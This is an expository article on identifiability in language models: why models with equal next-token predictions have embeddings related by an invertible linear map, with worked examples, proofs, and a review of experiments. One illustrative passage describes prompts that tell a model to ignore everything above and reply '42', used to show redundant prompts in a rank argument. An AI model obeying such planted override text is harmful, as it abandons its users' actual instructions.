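# Identifiability of latent variables from a predictive model's outputs

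## What it means to recover a hidden variable from predictions

A statistical model is identifiable when the distribution of the observable data is consistent with only one value of the model's parameters, so that anyone with enough data could in principle work out that value. This idea has more recently been applied to language models, which developers train only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Researchers have repeatedly found that the vectors a model computes while making its prediction also carry recognisable information about the text's sentiment, style or language. Identifiability theory concerns what can be determined from the predictions alone about those vectors, and about the unobserved properties of the text that they appear to follow.

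### Two models, one set of predictions

If two language models assign identical probabilities to every next token after every prompt, no test of their outputs can tell them apart, but their internal representations of the text can still be quite different. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) starts from the puzzle of why the same linear patterns nevertheless appear in one language model after another.

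The answer depends on the last step of the computation. A language model passes a prompt x through a stack of layers and ends with a list of d numbers, the embedding f(x). It also stores a weight vector for each token y in its vocabulary, the unembedding g(y), which again has d coordinates. The model scores each token by the inner product f(x)·g(y), and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

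p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Z(x), where Z(x) is the sum of exp(f(x)·g(y′)) over all tokens y′.

Z(x) is the normalising constant, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, showed that GPT-2, GPT-3, BERT and many image classifiers share this form. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the final-layer embedding from the hidden states of earlier layers. Those states affect the output only through further nonlinear processing, and most of the theory does not cover them.

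A toy case with two coordinates, two prompts and three tokens is enough to show the problem.

| Vector | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding of "The dog" | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Embedding of "The dogs" | (0, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Unembedding of "barked" | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Unembedding of "is" | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Unembedding of "are" | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

After "The dog", both models score "is" at 2 and the other two tokens at 0, which gives "is" a probability of about 0.79 and the others about 0.11 each. After "The dogs", "is" and "are" swap scores in both models. But the embeddings of the two prompts are at right angles in Model 1 and at 45 degrees in Model 2. A researcher who measured similarity by this angle would call the prompts unrelated in Model 1 and fairly close in Model 2.

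Model 2 is Model 1 after a shear of the plane, with a compensating change to the unembeddings. Models with equal outputs can differ more than this. If we add a third coordinate to every vector and set it to zero in every unembedding, the third coordinate of f(x) can hold anything, such as the square of the number of commas in the prompt, without changing any prediction. Marconato and colleagues draw a pair of equal-output models that differ in this looser way, where parallelograms among one model's embeddings are distorted in the other's.

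To find out what the predictions do fix, it helps to compare tokens with each other. Choose a reference token y0. The log-odds of a token y are log p(y|x) − log p(y0|x), and substituting the softmax formula gives

[f(x)·g(y) − log Z(x)] − [f(x)·g(y0) − log Z(x)] = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y0)).

The normalising constant Z(x) cancels in the log-odds because it is the same for every token that might follow a given prompt. Z(x) sums over the whole vocabulary and is nonlinear in the embedding, whereas the log-odds are linear in it. In the toy case, the log-odds of "is" against "barked" after "The dog" are 2 in both models. The log-odds depend only on differences between unembeddings, so adding the same vector to every unembedding changes no probability, as Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) note in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*.

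### Identifiable up to what?

Under the strict definition in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023), a model is identifiable if any two parameter values that produce the same distribution of observations are equal. The paper illustrates this with coins. The model of an ordinary biased coin is identifiable because enough tosses determine the probability of heads. In the other example, a computer program draws a hidden number from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and prints "heads" whenever the number is above zero. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so a mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 1 gives heads 84% of the time, and so does a mean of 50 with a standard deviation of 50. More tosses cannot distinguish these two cases, but they do determine the ratio, so the data still give some information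 about the hidden mechanism.

Neural networks fail the strict definition because, as Roeder and colleagues point out, swapping two neurons in a hidden layer together with their connections changes the parameters but not the network's function. The usual remedy is to weaken the definition. A model is identifiable *up to an equivalence relation* if any two parameter settings with equal distributions are equivalent in some stated sense. For the coin program, "equivalent" would mean having the same ratio. For language models, the relation of interest is an invertible linear map, meaning that one matrix converts every embedding in the first model into the corresponding embedding in the second, as the shear does in the table. Roeder and colleagues proved that equal predictions imply such a map, provided the unembeddings are varied enough.

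Whether a model is identifiable depends on which relation between models counts as equivalence. If any two models with equal predictions counted as equivalent, every model would be identifiable and the term would be meaningless. Equivalence up to a linear map is much stricter. Such a map keeps straight lines straight and parallel lines parallel, and if a flat boundary separates two groups of prompts in one model, some flat boundary separates them in the other. It does not preserve angles, lengths or the meaning of individual coordinates.

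### Latent variables, concepts and posteriors

So far the hidden objects have been the model's own vectors, but the text also has hidden causes. A latent variable is a quantity that helped produce the data but that nobody observes directly. From here on, a concept is a discrete latent variable with a human meaning, such as the language of a text or the grammatical number of its subject. A configuration, written c, is the set of values of all the concepts together. For example, two languages and two grammatical numbers make four configurations.

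Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, turn this picture into a probability model. Some process first draws a configuration c, and c then gives rise to both the prompt x and the next token y:

p(x, y) = Σ_c p(x|c) p(y|c) p(c).

The concepts are assumed to be discrete because many distinctions in text, such as topic, are categorical. The text may also leave concepts undetermined, since a speaker's intention can shape a sentence without being evident in its wording.

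Because the text may leave c open, the most that a prompt can offer is a posterior, p(c|x), the probability of each configuration given the prompt. Take the prompt "The sheep" and the single concept of number. Suppose that 60% of subjects are singular and 40% plural, and that "The sheep" opens one in a thousand texts with a singular subject and three in a thousand with a plural one. The plural then has posterior probability 0.0012 / (0.0006 + 0.0012), or two thirds. If "are" follows plural subjects 30% of the time and singular ones never, the correct prediction for "are" is 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.2. In general,

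p(y|x) = Σ_c p(y|c) p(c|x),

so in this model the prompt affects the next token only through the posterior. That gives some reason to expect traces of the posterior in the embedding of a good predictor. It is no proof, since several different posteriors, or several different sets of concepts, might lead to the same predictions.

### Why data alone do not reveal the latents

The worry is an old one in statistics. Suppose a process draws two independent numbers, z1 and z2, each from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and then an unknown and possibly very twisted function h turns the pair into the observation x. The density of the pair is proportional to exp(−(z1² + z2²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin. Plotted, the pairs form a round cloud, and a round cloud looks the same after a turn. Turn it by 45 degrees:

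w1 = (z1 + z2)/√2, w2 = (z2 − z1)/√2.

The new variables are again independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. A second process could therefore draw w1 and w2, undo the rotation, apply h, and produce exactly the same distribution of x. For an observation where the first process has both latents at 1, the second has one at about 1.41 and the other at 0. If z1 were formality and z2 sentiment, w1 and w2 would each be a blend of the two, and we could not determine from any amount of data whether the latents were the pure variables or the blends. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) describes this as a rotation that leaves p(x) unchanged but changes the posterior p(z|x).

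When h is linear, only Gaussian variables have this problem. Two independent variables with flat distributions fill a square instead of a round cloud, and tilting the square makes its coordinates dependent on each other. Independent component analysis (ICA), a standard method for separating mixed signals, uses such departures from the Gaussian shape.

This help disappears when h is an arbitrary nonlinear function. The review by Hyvärinen and colleagues traces the reason to a construction that Darmois published in 1952. For example, suppose we replace each person's weight with its percentile among people of the same height. The percentile is uniformly distributed at every height, so it is independent of height, and the original data can be fully recovered from the two. Height and this percentile could therefore be the independent hidden causes, but so could weight and the percentile of height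 among people of the same weight. Starting from a smooth mixture of the two measurements would give another candidate pair. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) states the general result that, for two or more independent latents, infinitely many generative models have the same distribution of x. It concludes that recovery needs assumptions about both the models and the data, so recovery may still succeed in practice where such assumptions hold.

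Making concepts discrete does not by itself make them identifiable. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, give an example in which the observation is one of two symbols. In the first model, concept A has probability 3/4 and produces the first symbol two-thirds of the time, while concept B always produces the second symbol. In the second model, two equally likely concepts each always produce a different symbol. Both models produce each symbol half the time. However, after the second symbol is observed, A and B are equally likely in the first model, while in the second model the symbol determines the concept.

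Nonlinear ICA resolved this problem by adding a second observed variable u, such as a time index or a class label, whose value changes the distribution of the latents. In the round cloud example, if the variance of z2 rises to 4 for some value of u while z1 keeps its variance of 1, the cloud becomes an ellipse. The turned variables w1 and w2 then have a covariance of (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, so they fail the requirement of independence at every value of u. An arbitrary nonlinear h needs more variation than this, so *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2018) requires the latents' distribution to change in enough linearly independent ways as u moves away from a reference value. Roeder and colleagues adapted this requirement to predictive models, with tokens in place of the values of u, and named it the diversity condition. In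 its common form, the vocabulary must contain d tokens whose unembeddings are linearly independent after a reference token's unembedding is subtracted from each.

### Model against model, and model against the source of the text

An ICA theorem assumes a process that generated the data and draws a conclusion about that process's latent variables. Roeder and colleagues' result, which applies to language models, assumes no such process and instead relates one model to another. In *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two properties and observe that most earlier work did not. *Statistical* identifiability means that repeated training yields the same representations, up to a simple transformation. *Structural* identifiability means that the representations match some latent part of the process that generated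 the data.

If every perfectly trained model matches the same latents up to an invertible linear map, the models must also match each other up to such a map. But models can match each other this way without matching the latents. In the toy table, both models give "The dog" and "The dogs" different embeddings, and a shear maps one model's embeddings to the other's. Grammatical number would explain the difference between the two phrases, but so would the presence of a final "s". Comparing more models with the same predictions and geometry would not show which explanation is correct.

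Matching a model to the source of its text also requires an account of that source, and nobody has the true account for natural language. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) therefore treats the "ground-truth" variables in the theorems as formal reference points, which specify the distinctions an investigator could recover from the available variation and assumptions. Identifiability then describes a class of internal structures compatible with the evidence and does not imply that one list of concepts is the real one. This seems the safer reading for ordinary text. In a simulation, the researcher wrote the program that generated the data, so one can take the variables literally and check the answer.

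### Unlimited data and perfect fit

Both kinds of theorem describe a limit that real training does not reach. Liu and colleagues assume enough data, a sufficiently expressive architecture and successful optimisation, so that the model's predictions converge to the true conditional distribution. Nelson and colleagues define their terms over the parameter settings that exactly minimise the expected loss. In practice, Nielsen and colleagues note, independently trained models almost never have exactly equal distributions, even with the same training data.

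Two models can make nearly the same predictions and still have very different embeddings. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two models, the measure of mismatch that next-token training reduces, can be arbitrarily small while their embeddings remain far from any linear relation.

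The impossibility results apply to practice more directly than the positive ones. If two sets of latents are indistinguishable with unlimited data, they are also indistinguishable with a finite dataset, and any preference for one over the other must come from the architecture, the training procedure or some further assumption. A positive theorem doesn't establish how close a trained model comes to the ideal case, which is why Roeder and colleagues followed their proof with measurements on trained networks, including GPT-2.

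## Why equal predictions force embeddings to agree up to a linear map

Roeder and colleagues proved a theorem about two language models that share a vocabulary and an embedding width d, and that assign the same probability to every token after every prompt. The proof uses only the log-odds and some linear algebra to show that one invertible matrix links the two models' embeddings.

### The proof

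Write f and g for the embeddings and unembeddings of one model, and f′ and g′ for those of the other. Equal probabilities mean equal log-odds, so for every prompt x and every token y

f(x)·(g(y) − g(y0)) = f′(x)·(g′(y) − g′(y0)).

For a single token, this is one linear equation in the d unknown coordinates of f(x). We therefore need d of them. Choose tokens y1 to yd, and let D be the d by d matrix whose columns are the differences g(y1) − g(y0), ..., g(yd) − g(y0). Let D′ be the matrix of the same tokens' differences in the other model. The d equations together read

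Dᵀ f(x) = D′ᵀ f′(x),

where ᵀ marks the transpose. The diversity condition guarantees that some choice of tokens makes D invertible, and multiplying both sides by the inverse of Dᵀ gives

f(x) = M f′(x), with M = (Dᵀ)⁻¹ D′ᵀ.

M depends only on the unembeddings of the chosen tokens, so the same matrix works for every prompt. The argument also does not depend on how f turns text into a vector, so the two models could have quite different architectures, as long as both end in the softmax of an inner product.

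It remains to show that M is invertible. Roeder and colleagues also assume that D′ is invertible, which implies that M is too. Nielsen and colleagues' 2025 version places conditions on only one model, but requires that model's embeddings, as well as its unembeddings, to span all d dimensions. If the vectors M f′(x) span the whole space, M has full rank and is therefore invertible.

A mirror argument handles the unembeddings. Substituting f(x) = M f′(x) into the log-odds equation gives

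f′(x)·Mᵀ(g(y) − g(y0)) = f′(x)·(g′(y) − g′(y0)).

Now hold the token fixed and vary the prompt. Two vectors that have the same inner product with each of d linearly independent embeddings must be equal, so

g(y) − g(y0) = (Mᵀ)⁻¹ (g′(y) − g′(y0)).

Wherever M stretches the embeddings, the inverse transpose shrinks the unembedding differences by the same factor, and the scores stay the same.

The conclusion holds for differences between unembeddings, not for the unembeddings themselves. Roeder and colleagues conclude in an appendix that a matrix alone converts one model's unembeddings into the other's, which is slightly too strong. Adding (5, 5) to every unembedding leaves the predictions unchanged, but if some token's unembedding is (0, 0), no matrix can turn it into (5, 5). Nielsen and colleagues avoid this problem by stating the result for differences.

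### A worked example

Two further models for the tokens "barked", "is" and "are" show the theorem at work with less convenient numbers than before. Model 3 has the unembeddings (1, 1), (3, 1) and (2, 2), in that order, and Model 4 has (0, 0), (1, 1) and (−1, 1). With "barked" as the reference token, the columns of D are (2, 0) and (1, 1), and those of D′ are (1, 1) and (−1, 1). The inverse of Dᵀ has rows (0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 1). Multiplying it by D′ᵀ gives

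M = [0.5, 0.5; −1.5, 0.5],

with a semicolon between the rows. We have computed M without looking at a single prompt. The table lists five prompts, with the log-odds of "is" and "are" against "barked" and the embedding that each model needs in order to produce them.

| Prompt | Log-odds of "is", "are" | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The dog" | 2, 0 | (1, −1) | (1, 1) |
| "The dogs" | 0, 2 | (0, 2) | (−1, 1) |
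| "My dog" | 3, 1 | (1.5, −0.5) | (1, 2) |
| "My dogs" | 1, 3 | (0.5, 2.5) | (−1, 2) |
| "The sheep" | 1, 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 1) |

In every row, M times the Model 4 embedding equals the Model 3 embedding. For "My dogs", the first coordinate is 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 2 = 0.5 and the second is −1.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 2 = 2.5.

### What a linear map preserves

The two models in the table share several patterns. In both, the step from "The dog" to "The dogs" equals the step from "My dog" to "My dogs". This step is (−1, 3) in Model 3 and (−2, 0) in Model 4. "The sheep" also lies halfway between "The dog" and "The dogs" in both models. A straight line separates the singular prompts from the plural ones in each model, so a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained to detect a concept from a model's vectors, would succeed in both. A probe with weights (−0.5, 0.5) in Model 3 and one with weights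 (−1, 0) in Model 4 both give −1 for the singular prompts, 1 for the plural ones and 0 for "The sheep".

Marconato and colleagues generalise this observation. Under suitable conditions, either all models that make the same predictions have a given linear property or none do. One such property is that the difference between "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference between "lucky" and "luckiest". This explains why models with equal predictions agree, but not why the pattern occurs.

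As before, the linear map between the models does not preserve angles. In Model 4, "The sheep" has a cosine similarity of 0.71 to both "The dog" and "The dogs". In Model 3, the similarity is still 0.71 to "The dogs" but 0 to "The dog". A researcher who relied on this measure would conclude that Model 3 treats "The sheep" as a plural, even though both models give "is" and "are" equal probability after it.

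Individual coordinates have no fixed meaning either. In Model 4, the first coordinate appears to represent only grammatical number, and the second distinguishes "The" from "My". In Model 3, both coordinates change with both number and the first word. The predictions give no reason to prefer Model 4's simpler coordinates.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, sort the measurements that researchers commonly make on embeddings by the largest family of maps that leaves them unchanged. Some of their entries are:

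| Family of maps | What stays the same |
|---|---|
| All invertible linear maps | Number of dimensions the vectors span; whether one subspace contains another |
| Rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling | Angles, cosine similarity, nearest neighbours, leading principal components |
| Rotations and reflections only | Lengths, distances, the size of a shift |

The theorem guarantees only what is in the top row. A reported cosine similarity describes one trained network. Yao and colleagues argue that anyone who attributes it to something more general must show that it is stable across training runs.

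They also distinguish steering vectors from probe weights, which software stores in the same format. Researchers add a steering vector to a model's internal state to change a concept in its output. The vector is a difference between embeddings, so M acts on it directly. Probe weights change by the inverse transpose of M, as unembedding differences do. In Model 4, the step from singular to plural and the weights of the number probe point in the same direction. In Model 3, they are (−1, 3) and (−0.5, 0.5), which are about 27 degrees apart. The angle between a probe and a steering vector therefore varies among models with identical predictions.

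### The causal inner product

Lengths and angles come from an inner product, a rule that turns two vectors into a number. The dot product is one example, and every symmetric positive definite matrix C defines an inner product uᵀCv. As Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, next-token training provides no reason to prefer any of them. The training loss depends on the vectors only through the predicted probabilities, and multiplying the unembeddings by an invertible matrix and the embeddings by its inverse transpose leaves those probabilities unchanged.

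Park and colleagues respond by adding a principle based on causal separability. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays the same. Language and gender are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations of English or French with male or female. Switching from English to French and switching from English to Russian are not separable, because a word cannot undergo both. Each concept has a direction shared by its unembedding differences, such as "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man" for gender. A *causal inner product* is any inner product that makes the directions of causally separable concepts orthogonal.

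Finding one from a long list of concepts would be impractical, so Park and colleagues make a statistical assumption. If we draw a word uniformly from the vocabulary, learning that it is French should tell us almost nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This links the inner product to the covariance matrix of the unembeddings, but does not determine it completely. Orthogonality supplies d(d − 1)/2 equations for a symmetric matrix with d(d + 1)/2 free entries, which leaves d numbers open. Park and colleagues have no principle for choosing these, and take the simplest option:

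⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(g)⁻¹ v.

This formula does remove the ambiguity that the theorem leaves. If a matrix B multiplies every unembedding, the covariance becomes B Cov(g) Bᵀ, and the factors of B cancel:

(Bu)ᵀ (B Cov(g) Bᵀ)⁻¹ (Bv) = uᵀ Cov(g)⁻¹ v.

Two models with equal predictions therefore agree on every angle between concept directions measured this way. Under Park and colleagues' assumptions, the formula's Cov(g)⁻¹ also converts a concept's unembedding direction into its steering direction. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) relies on this conversion when it uses the causal inner product to place contexts and tokens in one shared space.

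Park and colleagues tested the idea on 27 concepts in the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, including verb endings, plurals, gender and pairs of languages. Most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal under the causal inner product, while related ones, such as two verb endings, were not. To their surprise, the ordinary dot product also made most separable concepts orthogonal, though the causal inner product clearly improved on it. In the smaller Gemma-2B, the ordinary dot product did not reflect the concepts' meanings.

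The near-orthogonality is weaker evidence than it looks. Measuring with the inverse covariance amounts to *whitening* the unembeddings, or rescaling them so they vary equally in all directions. In the three-token example, whitening turns Model 3's unembeddings into the corners of an equilateral triangle, and does the same to Model 4's. Any three unembeddings that satisfy the diversity condition, even random ones, would also form an equilateral triangle after whitening.

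Real vocabularies are much larger than d, so whitening does not determine the result as completely. However, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, observe that random vectors in high dimensions are nearly orthogonal. The cosine between two of them has a standard deviation of 1/√d, or about 0.02 in the 2,048 dimensions of Gemma-2B. They found that, after whitening, "joy" and "sadness" were close to orthogonal, although opposites might be expected to point in opposite directions. Made-up categories of unrelated objects were also close to orthogonal, as were concepts in an untrained unembedding matrix.

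High dimension does not explain why related concepts are not orthogonal. Shared words could explain some of it, since the concept that takes "accept" to "accepts" and the one that takes "accept" to "accepted" both subtract the unembedding of "accept".

Park and colleagues also ran a steering experiment. When they shifted final embeddings in the male-to-female direction after prompts such as "Long live the", "queen" became more likely relative to "king", but the capitalised "King" did not. A shift in the final embedding changes each log-odds by exactly the inner product of the shift with the difference between the two words' unembeddings, so this experiment measures the same orthogonality again and does not independently support it. The causal inner product seems best regarded as a convention that equal-prediction models share. Finding two concepts orthogonal under it is little evidence that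 training separated them.

### Experiments on trained networks

To test how closely trained networks approach the theorem's result, Roeder and colleagues measured how well a linear map relates two sets of embeddings. They used canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which Hotelling introduced in 1936. Given the embeddings of the same inputs in two models, CCA finds a direction in each model so that the inputs' positions along the two directions correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs of directions, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and the score is the mean of all the correlations. A score of 1 means that an exact linear map exists, as it does for Models 3 and 4, and a score of 0 means no linear relation. Invertible linear maps, which the theorem allows between embeddings, do not change the score.

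CCA needs many more inputs than dimensions. With two prompts and two coordinates, a matrix can map any two linearly independent embeddings to any other two, so the score is perfect whatever the models have learned. Yao and colleagues cite a more general result that a measure invariant to all invertible linear maps generally cannot distinguish two models when the embeddings have at least as many dimensions as there are inputs.

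The 2020 experiments began with a simulation designed to satisfy every assumption. The inputs were points from a two-dimensional bell curve, along with 20 coordinates of pure noise, and the task was to sort them into 18 classes arranged around the origin. A small neural network supplied the correct labels, so a network of the same design could in principle match them perfectly. Roeder and colleagues trained two such networks from different random starting points, each with a two-coordinate embedding. The mean correlation reached its maximum after about 4,000 training steps.

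A harder test used photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset and contrastive learning, in which a network learns to pick out the right match from among distractors. The network received a patch from the top half of an image and had to identify the patch from the bottom half of the same image. Linear similarity between the 64-coordinate embeddings of separately trained networks rose during training. It also rose when Roeder and colleagues used more data and when they widened the hidden layers in steps from 64 units to 8,192. These trends suggest that the embeddings get closer to being linearly related as the networks approach the ideal of unlimited data and capacity.

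For language, they compared four pretrained GPT-2 models of different widths and depths. They ran about 2,000 sentences through each model and recorded the vectors at every token position in the last layer and three earlier ones. Most of the variation in such vectors lies in a few directions, and noise in the others can create spurious correlations, so they kept only the 16, 64, 256 or 768 directions of greatest variance before applying CCA, a combination known as SVCCA. The average correlation across all pairs of models was much stronger for the last layers than for the earlier ones.

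This pattern fits the theorem, but the experiment does not meet the theorem's conditions. The four models did not make equal predictions, and they differ in width, which the original theorem does not allow. Marconato and colleagues have since extended it to models of different widths by comparing only the parts of the embeddings that affect the predictions. Yao and colleagues also note that an SVCCA score can fall below 1 even when an exact linear map exists. A linear map can stretch a low-variance direction into a high-variance one, so SVCCA's first step may keep different information in two linearly equivalent models.

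More recently, Nelson and colleagues compared the embeddings of two copies of Pythia-160M, an open language model with 160 million parameters. The copies share an architecture and a training dataset but were trained separately. The best linear map between their embeddings left an average error of 13.1% of the diameter of the set of embeddings, compared with 15.0% for the best map limited to rotations, reflections, translations and uniform rescaling. Nelson and colleagues call the linear alignment excellent, but in the same comparison the linear errors were only 3.6% and 4.8% for pairs of masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of their input. The language models' embeddings are clearly similar, but a linear map relates them only roughly.

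Comparisons across different current models often concern the broader Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that neural networks are converging on a shared representation of the world. Yao and colleagues object that the hypothesis is neither true nor false until its proponents specify which differences between representations to ignore. If they ignore every difference that a linear map can remove, representations will match almost automatically on a small sample. Models of different widths and designs will generally not match if only rotations and reflections are ignored. Existing tests fall between these extremes because they compare angles or nearest neighbours, and models with equal predictions can still differ in either.

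### Why the theorem stops at the last layer

Each step of the proof relies on the log-odds being linear in f(x). This linearity holds only for the final embedding, but researchers often apply probes and steering vectors to intermediate layers.

The vectors in a hidden layer have at least as much freedom as the final embedding. *Adjustment for Confounding using Pre-Trained Representations* (2025) gives the basic argument. Suppose the network next multiplies the hidden vector h by a weight matrix W. Replacing h with Qh and W with WQ⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, leaves everything downstream unchanged. If the diversity condition holds, the final embeddings of two models with equal predictions can differ only by an invertible linear map. Their hidden vectors can also differ by a nonlinear distortion, such as cubing every coordinate, if the later layers are flexible enough to undo it.

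Yao and colleagues identify a case of this freedom in the attention mechanism of transformers, the standard architecture for language models. Attention weights each earlier token using the inner product of a "query" vector and a "key" vector. In the basic design, multiplying the queries by any invertible matrix and the keys by its inverse transpose leaves these inner products unchanged, just as with embeddings and unembeddings. The same change can alter the cosine similarities between keys, so KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding stored keys according to those similarities, could discard different tokens in two networks that compute exactly the same function.

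A positive result for hidden layers needs an extra assumption about the layers that follow. Nelson and colleagues prove one for the case where these layers barely distort distances. Suppose that the network's outputs are themselves identifiable, and that the later layers stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. The hidden vectors of two perfectly trained models then agree up to a rigid map, which allows only rotations, reflections and translations, with an error of at most

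ε = c √(2L + L²) Δ,

where c and Δ are constants that do not depend on the model. When L is zero the agreement is exact. It is also tighter than the agreement for final embeddings, because the assumption excludes any matrix Q that stretches the hidden vectors and leaves a later layer to shrink them again.

The bound tightens slowly, however. A distortion of 10% gives a square root of about 0.46, and 1% still gives 0.14. Nelson and colleagues tested the prediction on pairs of small autoencoders trained on handwritten digits, controlling the distortion through the shape of the activation function. As predicted, less distortion brought the two networks' hidden vectors closer together. They acknowledge that the condition is difficult to test in large pretrained models, and for these they rely on earlier findings that common regularisation methods push networks towards preserving distances.

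## How varied the tokens and the prompts must be

Two models with equal predictions have linearly related embeddings only if the tokens are varied enough, and in some versions of the theorem the prompts must be varied too. Both requirements are easier to check once we write a model's log-odds as a table.

### The log-odds as a table

Give every prompt a row and every token except the reference token a column, and fill each cell with the log-odds of that token after that prompt. Each cell is the inner product f(x)·(g(y) − g(y0)), so the whole table L is a product of two matrices,

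L = E U,

where E has one embedding per row and U has one unembedding difference per column. Any d columns of U form a difference matrix D.

The rank of a table is the number of linearly independent rows, which equals the number of linearly independent columns. E has only d columns, so L has rank at most d, however many prompts and tokens it covers. In the earlier example with "barked", "is" and "are", the row for "The dog" is (2, 0) and the row for "The dogs" is (0, 2). The row for "My dog" is (3, 1) = 1.5 × (2, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 2). The embeddings combine in the same proportions. In Model 3, the embedding of "My dog" is (1.5, −0.5) = 1.5 × (1, −1) + 0.5 × (0, 2). Adding "My dog" to the table therefore puts no new constraint on the model, and the rank counts only independent constraints.

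Suppose that E and U both have rank d. Then L also has rank d, and its columns span the same space as the columns of E. If a second model of the same width has the same table, L = E′U′, the columns of E′ must span that space too. Two bases of one space differ by an invertible matrix R, so

E = E′R and U = R⁻¹U′.

R is the transpose of the matrix M from the earlier proof. If either E or U has rank below d, then so does L. So E and U both have full rank exactly when L has rank d, and anyone who knows d and can see enough of the model's log-odds can check this without access to the model's internals.

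### What tokens and prompts contribute

In the earlier proof, varied tokens determined the embeddings and varied prompts determined the unembedding differences. The diversity condition has two forms. Roeder and colleagues require varied tokens in both models. Marconato and colleagues use the two-sided form, which requires both varied tokens and varied prompts, but in only one model.

A small example shows why a condition on the tokens of only one model would be too weak. Let the first model have embeddings (t, 0), where t varies from prompt to prompt, and unembeddings (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Its difference matrix is the identity, which is invertible. Let the second model have embeddings (t, t²) and unembeddings (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 0). Both models give log-odds of t and 0 after every prompt. But the first model's embeddings lie on a line and the second's lie on a parabola, so no invertible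 matrix maps one set to the other. Roeder and colleagues' condition excludes this pair because the second model's difference matrix is singular. The two-sided condition excludes it because the first model's embeddings do not span the plane.

A stricter variant, which Nielsen and colleagues used in 2025, requires the differences between the prompt embeddings and a reference prompt's embedding to span the space. The subtraction matters for networks that add a fixed bias to each token's score. Roeder and colleagues include the bias in the inner product by giving every prompt embedding an extra coordinate fixed at 1. Embeddings such as (1, 0) and (1, 3) span the plane, but their difference, (0, 3), has a zero in the fixed coordinate. This is true for any pair of prompts, so the differences can never span all d dimensions. A model written this way can satisfy the version with plain embeddings,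 which Marconato and colleagues adopt, but not the stricter one.

### Why a thousand paraphrases may add nothing

Adding a thousand paraphrases of a prompt to the table does not change its rank if the model makes the same predictions after each one, because the new rows are identical to the original prompt's row. The rank also stays the same if some paraphrases make the predictions less certain by shrinking all the log-odds by a fifth, because each of those rows is a multiple of the original.

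Marconato and colleagues define two questions as paraphrases if the log-odds of their answers are proportional, even if the expected answers are different tokens. Their example appends one of two questions to a text. The first asks whether the text is in English and expects "yes" or "no", and the second offers the options (A) English or (B) not. If the log-odds of "A" against "B" are always a fixed multiple of the log-odds of "yes" against "no", the second question provides no information about the text beyond what the first provides. Marconato and colleagues prove that, under a further condition on the spans, an invertible linear map relates the parts of the embeddings that determine the two answers.

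Very different prompts can be just as redundant. If a thousand prompts each contain a different novel followed by an instruction to ignore everything above and reply "42", a model that follows the instruction perfectly has the same next-token distribution for all of them, so together they contribute only one distinct row. The number of prompts and how different they look to a reader are therefore both poor guides to how much their next-token distributions vary.

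### Counting tokens and prompts

A difference matrix with d columns needs d + 1 tokens, because one of them serves as the reference. The prompt embeddings can span d dimensions only if there are at least d prompts. When d = 2, the three tokens "barked", "is" and "are" are just enough, and so are the two prompts "The dog" and "The dogs".

Language models easily have enough tokens, since their vocabularies often contain around 100,000 and their embeddings typically have a few thousand coordinates. Image classifiers may have too few labels. ResNet-50, a widely used one, was built for 1,000 labels but has 2,048 coordinates before its last layer, so no choice of weights would satisfy the condition.

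The same count appears in theorems about the latent variables behind data. *Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (Lachapelle and Lacoste-Julien, 2022) studies latent variables that change over time and produce a sequence of observations. The distribution of each latent has k parameters, which depend on past values and on actions such as those of a robot. With m latents, the paper's linear identifiability theorem requires km + 1 combinations of past values and actions. One combination is the reference, and the parameters' differences from it under the other km must be linearly independent. A bell curve whose mean and variance both change has k = 2, so three such latents need seven combinations. Lachapelle and Lacoste-Julien call this condition "sufficient variability" and describe it as the theorem's most important assumption.

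### Does random initialisation guarantee variety?

The differences between the tokens' unembeddings must also be linearly independent, which having enough tokens does not ensure. Roeder and colleagues consider independence a mild assumption for neural networks, because training starts from random weights and the weights that violate it have measure zero. With two coordinates, for example, three tokens violate it only when their unembeddings lie on one straight line, which has zero probability if they are drawn at random from a two-dimensional Gaussian.

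That is correct for the initial unembeddings, but training changes them. Suppose that each step multiplies one coordinate of every unembedding by 0.99, because training penalizes large weights and that coordinate does not help the predictions. After 2,000 steps the coordinate has about two billionths of its original size. It never reaches zero, so an invertible D stays invertible, but for practical purposes the model has lost a dimension. The argument also does not cover the embeddings of prompts, which depend on the text as well as on the weights.

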